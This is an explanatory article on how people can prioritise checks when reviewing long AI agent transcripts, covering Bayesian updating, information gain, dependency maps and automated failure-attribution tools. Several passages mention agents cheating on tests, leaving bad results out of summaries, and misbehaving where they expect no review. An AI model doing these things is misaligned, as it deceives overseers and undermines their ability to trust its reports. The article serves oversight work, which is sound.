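# Ordering human reviews of long agent trajectories to maximize information gained

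## What a reviewer of a long agent transcript has to decide

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads its instructions, writes some reasoning, calls a tool (such as a web browser, a Python interpreter or a command line), reads the result, and repeats until it submits an answer or runs out of budget. The full record of one run, with its messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool results in order, is called a trajectory or transcript. A person who has to rely on the agent's work can seldom read the whole record carefully, because a run can last hundreds of steps and checking even one properly may mean opening a data file or rerunning a command. The reviewer therefore has to choose which steps to check and in what order. The order matters because each verdict changes which of the remaining steps are worth checking.

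Reviewing a long agent transcript is harder than proofreading a long document because later steps depend on earlier ones. If the agent misreads a date at step 40, a table that uses the date at step 200 will be wrong too, even if the agent did nothing wrong at step 200. The originating fault is the step that is wrong in itself, in this case step 40. A reviewer who opens step 200 first and finds a wrong table knows only that an error occurred at that step or earlier.

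### How long the runs have become

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of the length of agent tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an agent is expected to complete half the time. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

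The exact horizons are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This hardly matters to a reviewer, because 27 hours divided by 2.3 is still about 12 hours of expert work, far more than anyone wants to redo to check it.

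A time horizon measures how hard a task is, though, and a hard task may not produce a long transcript. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. For a case study, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, collected 6,390 transcripts from nine models that made ten attempts at each of 71 hacking exercises. Most transcripts had between 100 and 800 messages, and many had more than 10,000 words. The models came out between February 2024 and May 2025, so runs on today's harder tasks are probably longer. However, transcripts of fewer than 100 messages tended to be the successful ones, and newer models succeed more often.

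METR's idea of a long task is something like debugging a complex system, where each fix turns up problems that "only make sense if you know what you already tried". A thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do one each. If people can't split the work without knowing about each other's parts, reviewers can't split the transcript that way either, because someone who starts in the middle has to learn, or assume, what happened before.

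### How people review transcripts now

Software usually reads every transcript, and people read some of them. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, call it impractical to read every transcript in a large dataset, and their guide collects what evaluators do instead. Evaluators do much of this work with scanners, which are automated methods for detecting patterns in the records. A scanner can be a plain text search or a second language model that answers a question about the first one's transcript. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* introduces an open-source tool with ready-made scanners for refusals, signs that a model knows it is being tested, and calls to tools that aren't available. People then compare a subset of the results with their own labels to check whether the scanner works.

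Crude methods can find large problems. In its case study, AISI had people read some failed runs from ten tasks, then used a program to count messages and search for phrases. About 30% of one model's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were variants of a refusal to help. The pass rate alone would have made this look like a lack of skill. But phrase searches depend on exact wording. When Dubois and colleagues searched a set of hacking transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", they caught a few refusals and missed others that were worded differently.

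AISI also used a language model to scan the agents' commentary one message at a time, and named this message-by-message scanning among the method's limitations. The limitation is serious for anyone looking for errors in a long piece of work. A message can make sense given what came just before it and still be wrong because of something 200 messages earlier, and a scanner that sees only that message can't detect the error.

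The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a more elaborate system to measure how often models cheat on its tests. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes three reviewer models that each receive a whole transcript, a rubric of known ways to cheat on that test, and information about the intended solution. Each model returns the categories that apply, with a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI reports the detections whose average confidence is 5 or more. This output gives a human reviewer a list of places to start, which is much better than reading from the first page. But a confidence of 7 can't be treated as a 70% chance of cheating until someone has checked how often detections with that score are correct.

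OpenAI applies more automated checks to its own internal agents before humans respond. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four layers: activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal state), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. METR's process has fewer stages. It launches six runs for each task, about 1,000 in all, and uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag possible cheating. Several people then check the flagged runs and settle any changes to the scores. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, although the runs alone could in theory finish in about a day.

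Dubois and colleagues suggest reading only the start and end of some transcripts, to cover more of them, or reading about five turns on either side of a moment of interest. They also suggest looking for runs that came close to a message limit, and for successes with suspiciously few steps, which may point to a shortcut. This advice is useful for finding transcripts worth opening, but less useful to a reviewer who has already opened one, believes that something in it is wrong, and has an hour to review it. The review budget is the number of checks, or the minutes of human time, available for one transcript. How a reviewer should use it depends on what the review is for.

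### Accepting the work, finding the error, judging intent

The first kind of reviewer receives the agent's work and has to decide whether to use it. One serious fault is enough to reject the work, whichever step it is in. Small faults that don't change the result don't matter. METR's rescoring is a decision of this kind because the reviewers have to determine whether a recorded success should stand.

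By contrast, an engineer who wants to repair the agent usually knows already that the run failed, so more proof of failure adds nothing. The engineer needs to find where the run went wrong, which could mean either an originating fault or the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failed run into a successful one. Suppose an agent mislabels a chart at step 30 and reads the wrong price column at step 90, and only the price mistake makes the run fail. Both steps are originating faults, but step 90 is the decisive error. Dubois and colleagues mention a rough way to look for something similar, which is to ask a language model to find the "critical juncture" where the agent left a known good solution.

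The reviewer also has to decide whether the agent misbehaved on purpose. The final result may not help with this. CAISI's reviewer models can flag cheating that led directly to a successful solution, and a person who opened only failed runs would miss every such case. A wrong step is not enough to show intent either. An agent that leaves bad results out of its summary may have been careless or may have meant to hide them, and the evidence of which it was is likely to be in its reasoning or in what it had seen before writing the summary. Past mistakes are also a weaker guide to where to look for deliberate misconduct, because an agent that anticipates the review can misbehave where it expects nobody to check.

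These reviewers therefore respond differently to the same finding. Suppose the first check reveals an obvious, fatal error in a table. The person deciding on acceptance can reject the work and stop. The engineer has to find out whether the error came from an earlier step. A misconduct investigator has learned very little, and may want to read what the agent wrote to itself when it made the table.

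### A sales forecast in eight blocks

In an invented example, an agent prepares a sales forecast from a company's files. Its transcript is divided into eight blocks, each a group of consecutive steps that a reviewer judges as one unit. The reviewer believes that the forecast is wrong and, for simplicity, that exactly one block contains the originating fault. The last column gives the probability the reviewer assigns to each block containing that fault.

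| Block | What the agent does | Probability that the fault is here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Load data | 0.02 |
| 2 | Parse dates | 0.03 |
| 3 | Remove duplicates | 0.05 |
| 4 | Drop incomplete records | 0.10 |
| 5 | Join prices | 0.10 |
| 6 | Choose the evaluation split | 0.20 |
| 7 | Fit and score the model | 0.40 |
| 8 | Write the summary | 0.10 |

(The evaluation split in block 6 is the division of the data into a part for fitting the forecasting model and a part for testing it. A careless split lets the model see the answers in advance, and its score then looks better than it should.)

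The reviewer has two kinds of check. One is a step check, which takes 5 minutes. In it, the reviewer decides whether a block is right given the inputs it received, even if those inputs are false. Suppose that in block 2 the agent swapped the day and month wherever it could, so that it read 3 April as 4 March. In a step check on block 3, the reviewer takes the table from block 2, with its wrong dates, and checks whether the agent removed the duplicate rows and kept the rest. It did, so block 3 passes.

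In a state check, the reviewer decides whether everything the agent has produced up to a given point is still right. This takes 20 minutes, as long as four step checks. For a state check after block 3, the reviewer compares some orders from the company's original files with the cleaned table. An order from 3 April appears in the table under 4 March, so the check fails. The reviewer now knows that the fault is in block 1, 2 or 3, but not which one. If the check had passed, it would have cleared all three blocks, provided that an error in any of them would still have been visible in the table.

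### Putting numbers on a check

After each check the reviewer should revise the probabilities, and Bayes' rule is the way to do it. Write $P(i)$ for the probability that the fault is in block $i$ before the check, and $r$ for the result. Then

$$P(i \mid r) = \frac{P(r \mid i)\,P(i)}{P(r)}$$

In words: multiply the old probability of each block by the chance of seeing this result if the fault were there, then divide by the overall chance of the result, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. The chance that a reviewer who checks a faulty step notices the fault is the detection probability. Set it to 1 for now, and assume as well that the reviewer never sees a fault where there is none. If a step check on block 7 then comes back clean, the new probability for block 6 is:

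- chance of a clean result: $1 - 0.40 = 0.60$
- new probability for block 6: $1 \times 0.20 / 0.60 \approx 0.33$

Block 7 drops to zero, and each of the other blocks rises by the same factor of about 1.67.

Entropy measures how uncertain the reviewer is about where the fault lies. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty of one fair coin toss, and its formula is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the current probability of block $i$. Entropy is zero when the reviewer is sure of the block and highest when all blocks are equally suspect. With eight blocks:

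- all equally likely: $-8 \times \tfrac{1}{8} \times \log_2 \tfrac{1}{8} = 3$ bits
- the forecast: $0.113 + 0.152 + 0.216 + 3 \times 0.332 + 0.464 + 0.529 = 2.47$ bits

So the reviewer's suspicions, strong as they look in the table, amount to only about half a bit more than knowing nothing.

The information gain of a check $c$ is the fall in entropy that the reviewer can expect from making it. It is the entropy now, minus the average entropy afterwards, with each possible result weighted by its probability:

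$$IG(c) = H - \sum_r P(r)\,H(\text{after } r)$$

For the step check on block 7, a fault there ends the search and leaves zero entropy, while a clean result leaves 2.50 bits spread over the other seven blocks:

- expected entropy afterwards: $0.40 \times 0 + 0.60 \times 2.50 = 1.50$ bits
- information gain: $2.47 - 1.50 = 0.97$ bits

The clean result leaves the reviewer slightly more uncertain than before (2.50 bits against 2.47), because it removes the leading suspect and spreads the remaining probability more evenly. A single result can increase uncertainty, but information gain is an average over the possible results and is never negative. A reviewer who always makes the check with the largest immediate gain, without planning later checks, follows a greedy rule.

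Entropy has a blind spot, which is that all blocks count alike. A clumsy sentence in the summary and an error that doubles the forecast add the same amount of uncertainty if they are equally likely. The value of information starts from the decision instead. It is the expected improvement in the reviewer's final decision from making a check, before subtracting the cost of the check. With $a$ for the available actions and $U(a)$ for how well each turns out,

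$$VOI(c) = \sum_r P(r)\,\max_a E[U(a) \mid r] \;-\; \max_a E[U(a)]$$

The first term is what the reviewer can expect by acting on the best option after each result, and the second is the best the reviewer can do without the check. Suppose now that the reviewer isn't sure there is a fault at all and puts the chance at 0.3. Using a faulty forecast would lose the company \$1,000, and having the work redone correctly costs \$400. Without a check, the better choice is to accept the forecast. Take a check that would settle whether the forecast is faulty:

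- expected loss without the check: $0.3 \times 1{,}000 = 300$ dollars; with it, $0.3 \times 400 = 120$ dollars
- value of information: $300 - 120 = 180$ dollars

If redoing the work cost \$1,200, the reviewer would do better to accept the forecast even after learning that it was faulty. The check would still yield 0.88 bits about whether the forecast was faulty, but its value would be zero because no result could change the decision.

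## Splitting the transcript and mapping which steps depend on which

The reviewer of the sales forecast began with eight blocks already marked out. A real transcript is a few hundred messages in the order they happened, and that order is a poor guide to what depends on what. A step may use a table from much earlier and nothing from the steps in between. A reviewer who knows this can go straight from a wrong result to the table behind it, so it is worth drawing a map before choosing any checks:

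1. Group the steps into blocks.
2. For each block, write down what it reads (the files, tables, numbers and decisions it takes from elsewhere) and what it writes (those it leaves for later).
3. Draw an arrow from one block to another wherever the later block uses something the earlier one wrote.

For the forecast, the second stage gives this:

| Block | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Load data | Company's order files and price list | Raw orders; price table |
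| 2. Parse dates | Raw orders | Dated orders |
| 3. Remove duplicates | Dated orders | Orders without duplicates |
| 4. Drop incomplete records | Orders without duplicates | Cleaned orders |
| 5. Join prices | Cleaned orders; price table | Priced orders |
| 6. Choose the evaluation split | Priced orders | Fitting part; testing part |
| 7. Fit and score the model | Both parts | Forecast; score |
| 8. Write the summary | Forecast; score | Summary |

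Nearly all the arrows run from one block to the next. The exception is the price table, which goes straight from block 1 to block 5 and doesn't depend on the cleaning in blocks 2 to 4. A reviewer who finds swapped dates in block 2 can therefore keep an earlier verdict that the price table is right. Likewise, finding that the agent loaded last year's price list is no evidence against blocks 2 to 4. A state check after block 4 has to cover both tables, because checking the orders alone won't reveal a wrong price.

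### How large to make a block

A block is about the right size when the reviewer can say what went in, what should have come out, and whether it did.

A tool call without its result is too small a unit to review. A reviewer can't judge a command to open a file, for example, before seeing what it returned and how the agent interpreted it. Programs that split transcripts also try to keep calls with their results. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) joins each tool call to the first unmatched result after it. *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cuts long transcripts into segments and shifts the boundaries so that, where possible, a request stays with its result and a delegated task stays with the work done on it.

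Blocks can also be too large. If the reviewer merged blocks 2 to 4 into one called "clean the data", a failed step check wouldn't show which of the three was wrong, and to pass the block the reviewer would have to judge three decisions at once. One warning sign is that the reviewer wants to answer "partly right". Another is that an arrow starts in the middle of a block, for example because the summary includes the number of duplicates removed.

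When an agent runs the same failing command thirty times, a reviewer needs to see the loop as a whole to judge when the agent should have stopped. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) look for loops separately, because the dependencies between steps don't capture them, and pick out the earliest step that starts or sustains the repetition. Removing this part reduced the share of failed runs in which the method named the right step from 50% to 33% on one dataset, but only from 33% to 31% on another.

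### What a verdict on a later block can mean

Suppose the reviewer has found the swapped dates in block 2. What the agent did afterwards can relate to that error in four ways:

- It can be wrong in itself. In block 4 the agent might also have thrown out every order with an empty discount field, when an empty field only meant that there was no discount. Correct dates wouldn't help.
- It can be right given wrong inputs. In block 6 the agent fits the model on orders up to the end of March and tests it on later ones, which is sensible. But an order from 3 April now carries the date 4 March, so it ends up in the fitting part.
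- It can be unaffected. The price table is, and so is the choice of rows to delete in block 3, if the agent matched duplicates by order number.
- It can repair the error. In block 5 the agent might notice orders dated before the product had a price, go back to the raw files and read the dates again.

A reviewer who misses a repair may reject good work. The fault in block 2 is real, but it never reaches the forecast.

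Jiang and colleagues use a finer set of labels, and their example shows most of them in one short run. The error originates at step 5, where the agent assumes that a parameter is 40 without opening the configuration. At step 12 it continues the calculation with 40, which carries the error forward. A step check would fail step 5 but pass step 12. Step 15, a remark that the network connection is fine, is irrelevant. The error shows at step 20, when the agent gives the user a wrong result, and the user then points out that the configured value is 42.

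There is a simple rule behind this. Write $S_i$ for "block $i$ passes its step check" and $O_i$ for "the output of block $i$ is right", and assume that the reviewer's verdicts are correct and the map is complete. Then

$$S_i \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{j \to i} O_j \;\Rightarrow\; O_i$$

If a block is right given its inputs, and everything it took from earlier blocks is right, then its output is right. So if a block passes its step check but its output is wrong, at least one of its inputs must be wrong, and the reviewer can follow the arrows back to find it. A right output doesn't guarantee that the inputs were right, because a repair can produce a right output from a wrong input.

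### When to reopen a verdict

Suppose the reviewer passes blocks 3, 6 and 7 in step checks before finding the fault in block 2. Those passes still show that the agent did each step correctly given its inputs, but they are now much weaker evidence that the results are right. The agent split the data by a sound rule, but the fault in block 2 made the split leak later orders into the fitting part. It then scored the model correctly on that split, but the leak inflated the score too much for it to be usable. The reviewer can tell this without repeating the checks because the map shows that blocks 3 to 8 depend on block 2.

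Some verdicts do need a second look, though. If the reviewer failed block 7 because the score looked too good, the fault in block 2 may fully explain the score, and the reviewer should check block 7 again with correct inputs. A pass is also doubtful if the reviewer used the faulty output as the standard, for example by checking the split against the wrong dates. After someone corrects the dates and reruns the work, the old verdicts still apply only where the agent repeats the same steps. If the same script runs on the new table, the reviewer can keep the verdict on the script and check only the new numbers, but any steps the agent chooses afresh are new blocks that need their own review.

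Suppose blocks 1 to 4 have all passed their step checks, but a state check after block 4 fails. By the rule above, this can't happen, so either one of the verdicts is wrong or the map is missing something. The reviewer then has to recheck the blocks that passed, perhaps starting with those checked least carefully.

### How programs draw the arrows

Mapping several hundred steps by hand could use up the whole review budget, so several groups have built software to do it. Most of these systems were designed to identify the faulty step, but a human reviewer can use their dependency maps without relying on their conclusions.

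DeFA, built by Deng and colleagues, maps two kinds of dependency between steps. The first kind follows from how the agent's software works, such as the link between a tool request and its result. A language model writes rules for matching these steps, and an ordinary program applies them. The second kind depends on meaning, such as when a calculation uses a number from an earlier page. To find these links, the language model reads one segment in full alongside summaries of all the others. DeFA then marks steps that may break the task's requirements, traces each problem back to its source and forward through later steps, and keeps the result as a smaller map called a failure propagation graph.

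One example comes from Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs in which people have marked the decisive error. The task was to count the films that two rankings had in common. One agent fetched a ranking at step 12, another compared the lists at step 16, and step 19 gave the answer as five. DeFA's graph for this is $12 \to 16 \to 19$, so a reviewer who has it needs to open only those three steps. The table from step 12 correctly had *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, with *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it. At step 16 the agent put *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten and left out *Demon Slayer*, so it missed a match, and the right count was six. The error therefore began at step 16, and step 19 followed correctly from the wrong inputs it received.

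Deng and colleagues also tested whether a shortlist of suspicious steps would work as well without the arrows. They gave the final judging model the same steps and evidence, removing only the propagation arrows and their explanations. The share of runs in which the model named the exact step fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. This is fairly strong evidence that mapping the dependencies between steps helps.

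*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) searches a transcript from coarse to fine. It cuts the transcript into windows of equal length and describes each at three levels: the stage of the work, a summary of each step, and the original text. It finds suspicious stages first, then suspicious steps within them, and checks the original text to confirm. It also labels the links between suspicious steps. A later step may build on an earlier one, repeat it, ignore it, introduce a new error or correct an old one. Some steps are dead ends whose output nothing uses. A human reviewer can safely skip these unless their output should have been used.

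FALAT ends with a local check. After choosing a step, the program compares it with up to two steps on either side, and a language model generates arguments for and against each one as the true source. Rafi and colleagues added this check because once a model has picked a plausible step, its later output tends to justify that choice. People also tend to justify their first choice, and a human reviewer can apply the same check with little effort by reading the two steps before and the two steps after the suspected one.

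For coding agents, it is useful to separate steps that only inspect files from steps that change something. *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses this distinction to arrange a run as a tree. Inspection steps stay attached to the current state of the project, and each step that changes something starts a new state. Adding the tree to an earlier version of the system raised its F1 score (which combines the share of flagged steps that are wrong with the share of wrong steps that are flagged) from 28–29% to 46–48%, depending on the model, and reduced the amount of text the model had to process. Inspection steps can still cause failures, though. The misreading at step 16 in the film example changed no file but ruined the answer.

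Li and colleagues also labelled the faults in their test runs by hand, using a procedure close to what a human reviewer would do with a map. The annotator starts from the failed test, finds the step that directly produced the error, and traces back through the earlier decisions that led to it until the preceding steps contain no error or are unrelated to the failure. Two of the researchers independently labelled a random 15% of the runs. Their agreement on the critical step was 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is decent, but they knew the work and had the reference solution, so an ordinary reviewer should expect some disagreement about where a chain begins.

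### Testing whether a map helps

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is closer to human review because it deals with which of an agent's decisions its user should verify and where the evidence is. One of its examples is an agent that drops incomplete records, as in block 4. Dropping them may be reasonable, but it can change which population the analysis describes, so the user might want a say.

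Their map is called the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, and a program builds it without using a language model. The program cuts the transcript into pieces of evidence, each a paragraph of the agent's reply or a tool call with its result, and records where each piece appears in the original. It groups the pieces into behaviours, each made up of what the user asked for, what the agent did and what the agent reported. It then groups the behaviours by task, with arrows showing where one task explicitly refers to an earlier one or follows it. For code, the groups are functions and similar units, and the arrows show which function calls another or passes data to it.

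To test the graph, Sun and colleagues built AgentMonBench, which has three subsets of 100 examples each:

- In SpecGAP, they deleted 484 requirements from the documents describing software projects. The model under test has to find behaviour in the code that the shortened document no longer specifies.
- In SilentSwap, they changed the meaning of the code in five places per project, in ways that the project's own tests don't catch. The model has to find all five.
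- In FeedbackTrace, they took real sessions between users and coding agents and cut each one off just before the user objected to something. The model has to name the decision that the user should have been asked about.

Two people reviewed the reference answers independently and agreed on 92.4%, 93.6% and 93.0% of them respectively. Eight language models then took the test, once with the original material and once with the graph. Averaged over the eight, on scales from 0 to 1:

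| Subset | What the score measures | Without graph | With graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Locating the relevant code | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| SpecGAP | Identifying the missing requirement | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| SilentSwap | Locating the changed code | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| SilentSwap | Explaining the change | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| FeedbackTrace | Citing at least one correct piece of evidence | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| FeedbackTrace | Describing the decision to verify | 0.42 | 0.47 |

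Only FeedbackTrace uses transcripts, and its gains are modest. The gains were larger on long inputs. For the three models that Sun and colleagues examined by length, the score for citing correct evidence rose by 0.11 on the longest third of the sessions. Grouping also seems to matter about as much as the arrows. Breaking up the behaviours but keeping the rest of the graph lowered the three models' scores by 0.04 to 0.12, while keeping the behaviours but listing them without tasks or arrows lowered the scores by 0.03 to 0.10. A reviewer with no time to draw arrows would probably still benefit from dividing the transcript into sensible blocks.

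The graph didn't always help. GPT-5.6 Terra cited correct evidence more often on FeedbackTrace with the graph but described the decision no better (0.508 with the graph, 0.513 without). DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was no better at identifying missing requirements on SpecGAP (0.372 against 0.376), and GPT-5.6 Sol explained the code changes exactly as well with the graph as without it. False alarms are a bigger worry, because a person has to spend time on each one. In a separate test on 50 FeedbackTrace sessions with nothing worth raising, the graph cut the share of sessions with a false alarm from 36% to 16% for GLM-5.3, but only from 88% to 84% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

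A reader can also have a map and still misunderstand the steps it points to. Sun and colleagues examined the failures of three models on FeedbackTrace and found that the model had been given all the relevant evidence in every case. The readers in these tests were language models, so how much a map would help a human reviewer is still a guess. People may benefit more, since they can't take in 50,000 words at a sitting, or less, if they mistrust a map they didn't make.

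### Where maps go wrong

The most common defect in these maps is probably a missing arrow. Software easily detects when one step writes a file and a later step reads it. It has more trouble tracing a number that the agent saw at step 5 and retyped at step 90, or a conclusion that the agent reworded along the way. FALAT processes its windows separately, and Rafi and colleagues warn that it may miss links between distant steps. In Deng and colleagues' tests, the true faulty step never reached the final comparison in about 17% of runs. Drawing every possible arrow would not solve the problem. A language model has much of the earlier transcript in view whenever it writes, so almost any step could have influenced any later one, and a map with all those arrows would not help reviewers choose what to check.

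Jiang and colleagues give a suspicious step a small fixed weight, 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, when the map shows no path from it to the failure, so that a missing link doesn't rule the step out. A human reviewer can likewise avoid setting a block's probability to zero just because no arrow leads from it. This leads to some wasted checking. On 50 telecommunications runs, their generally lenient method found 36% of the true causes, compared with about 27% for the best simple alternative, but only 20% of the steps it named were true causes, compared with 23%.

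Unstated assumptions shared by several blocks are harder to see. Suppose the agent takes every amount to be in US dollars, although the company also sells in Canada. It then misreads the Canadian prices in block 5, and in block 8 it adds up sales targets in two currencies. The map shows block 8 downstream of block 5, so a reviewer who finds both errors may assume that the first caused the second. In fact both come from the currency assumption, and fixing block 5 will not fix block 8. The map should therefore include the assumption as a separate item, with an arrow to every block that relies on it. More generally, one error can make another more likely without passing it any data. *EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) models failed runs this way, with links between types of error, whereas most earlier methods look for a single decisive error. In such runs the convenient assumption that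 exactly one block is faulty is false, so finding one fault is a reason to keep looking.

Errors of omission don't belong to any step. If the agent never subtracts returned goods, all eight blocks can pass their step checks because everything the agent did was done properly. Comparing the tables with the original order files won't reveal the omission. The reviewer needs an idea of what the work should contain that doesn't come from the transcript. FALAT has a language model write down what the work should involve and what could go wrong, based on the task, the available tools and the failed answer, before it looks at the intermediate steps. Rafi and colleagues leave the steps out at this stage because an agent's account of its own work can be coherent and still rest on an early mistake. Jiang and colleagues add each missing action to the map as an item, with an arrow to the step it would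 have changed. In the forecast, that would be an empty block labeled "subtract returns" between blocks 4 and 5, and the reviewer can give it a probability like any other block.

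## Estimating which steps are likely to be wrong and which would matter

The reviewer of the sales forecast initially gave block 7 a 40% chance of being wrong and block 1 a 2% chance. A reviewer can estimate these probabilities by counting where earlier faults turned up, asking a language model to read the transcript, or using signals from the agent's own model. These methods all help to find steps that are probably wrong. Whether a wrong step changed the result is a separate question, and the most direct way to answer it is to run the task again.

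### Counting past faults

Suppose the company has traced 100 earlier failed forecasts by the same agent to a single block each, and 40 of the faults were in block 7. Then 0.40 is a natural starting probability. A smaller record needs some care, because a block with no recorded faults would start at zero, and under Bayes' rule nothing could ever raise it. A common fix is to add one imaginary fault to every block. With $c_i$ past faults in block $i$, $n$ past faults in all and eight blocks,

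$$P(i) = \frac{c_i + 1}{n + 8}$$

With 100 cases, this changes the estimates little, moving block 7 from 0.40 to 0.38 and block 1 from 0.02 to 0.03. With ten cases, four of them in block 7, it would move block 7 from 0.40 to 0.28.

Records like these are biased toward the steps that reviewers checked most closely. Reviewers who have always looked hardest at model fitting will have found most of their faults there. A new version of the agent may also go wrong in other places.

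A reviewer without records can use rough figures from public data. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports the average position of the decisive error in several collections of failed runs. In four of them, with average run lengths between 9 and 52 steps, it came roughly a third of the way through. The paper also reports how often the longest step is the decisive error. On the long runs in Who&When, the collection that supplied the film example, this crude guess was right about 20% of the time, against 5% for a random pick. GPT-4o did worse on the same runs with each of the three search methods described below.

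### The Who&When study

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built the Who&When dataset to test whether language models could trace failures without human help, a task they called automated failure attribution. The dataset has 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm generated 126 of these systems, each for a different question, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other system is Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents that do things such as browse the web and open files. Its logs have up to 130 steps.

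The annotators had to name the responsible agent and the decisive error, which Zhang and colleagues define by a counterfactual. Write $Z(\tau) = 1$ if run $\tau$ fails and $0$ if it succeeds. Take the mistaken action at step $t$, replace it with a correct one, leave the earlier steps alone and adjust the later ones accordingly. If $\tau^{(t)}$ is the resulting run, the decisive error is at

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\,\}$$

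Three experts on AI agents applied this by reading the logs. Each took a third of the logs, named an agent and a step for each failure, explained the choice, and marked any label they doubted. They discussed the doubtful labels until all three agreed, then checked one another's work. This took them 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure. If an agent had failed to find something on the web, the annotator had to visit the same pages to see whether the information was there. Even so, each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

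Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o and tried three ways of searching them. In the first, the model reads the whole log at once and names an agent and a step. In the second, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake. The third is a binary search (a form of half-splitting), in which the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake and repeats this on the chosen half until one step is left. The averages below give equal weight to short and long logs, and to tests with and without the correct answer to the question.

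| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The best accuracies, 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step, come from different methods. The step accuracy is hardly better than guessing, and it fell to nearly zero for all three methods on logs of more than 90 steps. A reviewer in 2025 who went straight to the step the model selected would usually have opened the wrong one.

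The answers were still somewhat useful. On the Magentic-One logs, the model that read everything at once came within five steps of the decisive error 43% of the time, although that eleven-step window covers much of a short log. All three methods also correctly identified the web-browsing agent as responsible for the most failures. So running even a weak judge over many old transcripts can help estimate fault rates for different kinds of work.

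### What newer judges reach on the same failures

Accuracy rose a great deal within about a year. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, prompted five commercial models to find the decisive error in Who&When. The models named the right step in 43% to 52% of the short logs and 25% to 39% of the long ones. The best results in any setting of the 2025 tests were 25.5% on short logs and 8.8% on long ones. GPT-5.6 Terra did best on the short logs and Opus 4.8 on the long ones, but the long-log percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 runs, in which a single run changes the score by about four points.

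More elaborate methods don't always beat a direct question to a strong model. ErrorProbe, which passes a log through several stages of analysis and verification, reached 49% on short logs when Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues ran it with GPT-5, but only 16% on long ones. Their own method, SOAP, reached 48% and 34% with a small open model that never has to write an answer. (Their long logs average 52 steps and those of Zheng and colleagues 29, so the long-log results of the two papers aren't comparable.)

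SOAP tries to correct an error that Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call downstream contamination. An agent's mistake may look ordinary, while the steps after it fill up with error messages and failed retries, so a method that scores each step separately will tend to pick one of those later steps. In one of their examples, an agent has to identify a command shown in a video. At step 1 it submits code that loops over a search result without allowing for an empty one, and at step 2 the program crashes. Step 2 gets the higher score, although step 1 caused the crash.

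The method works in two stages. First, the small model turns every step into a list of numbers, and SOAP gives a high score $S_i$ to steps that don't fit the patterns it has extracted from other failed runs. Then it uses the model's attention weights (which show how much the model draws on each earlier step when it reads a later one) to pass suspicion backwards:

$$\tilde S_i = S_i + \gamma B_i$$

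Here $B_i$ is the average score of the later steps that draw on step $i$, weighted by how much they draw on it, and $\gamma$ sets how much $B_i$ counts. The second stage raised accuracy from 39% to 48% on short logs but added only about one point on long logs. Simply taking the earliest of the five highest-scoring steps cut accuracy on short logs to 21%. So a reviewer who finds a suspicious late step should follow its dependencies back, as in the previous section's map, rather than assume that earlier steps are better candidates.

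### Signals from the agent's own model

There is little good evidence that low confidence, measured by the probabilities a language model assigns to what it writes, is a sign of trouble. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) used several confidence measures to predict whether customer-service agents would succeed. On retail tasks, one standard measure had an AUROC between 0.37 and 0.61 for four models. AUROC is the chance that a successful run scores higher than a failed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Three of the four models were below 0.5, which means those agents were, if anything, more confident when they failed.

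Part of the trouble is that a model gives low probability to unusual text, and a correct tool call is unusual text. Oh and colleagues cancel this out by comparing the finished model $\pi$ with a version from before reinforcement learning, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$A(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

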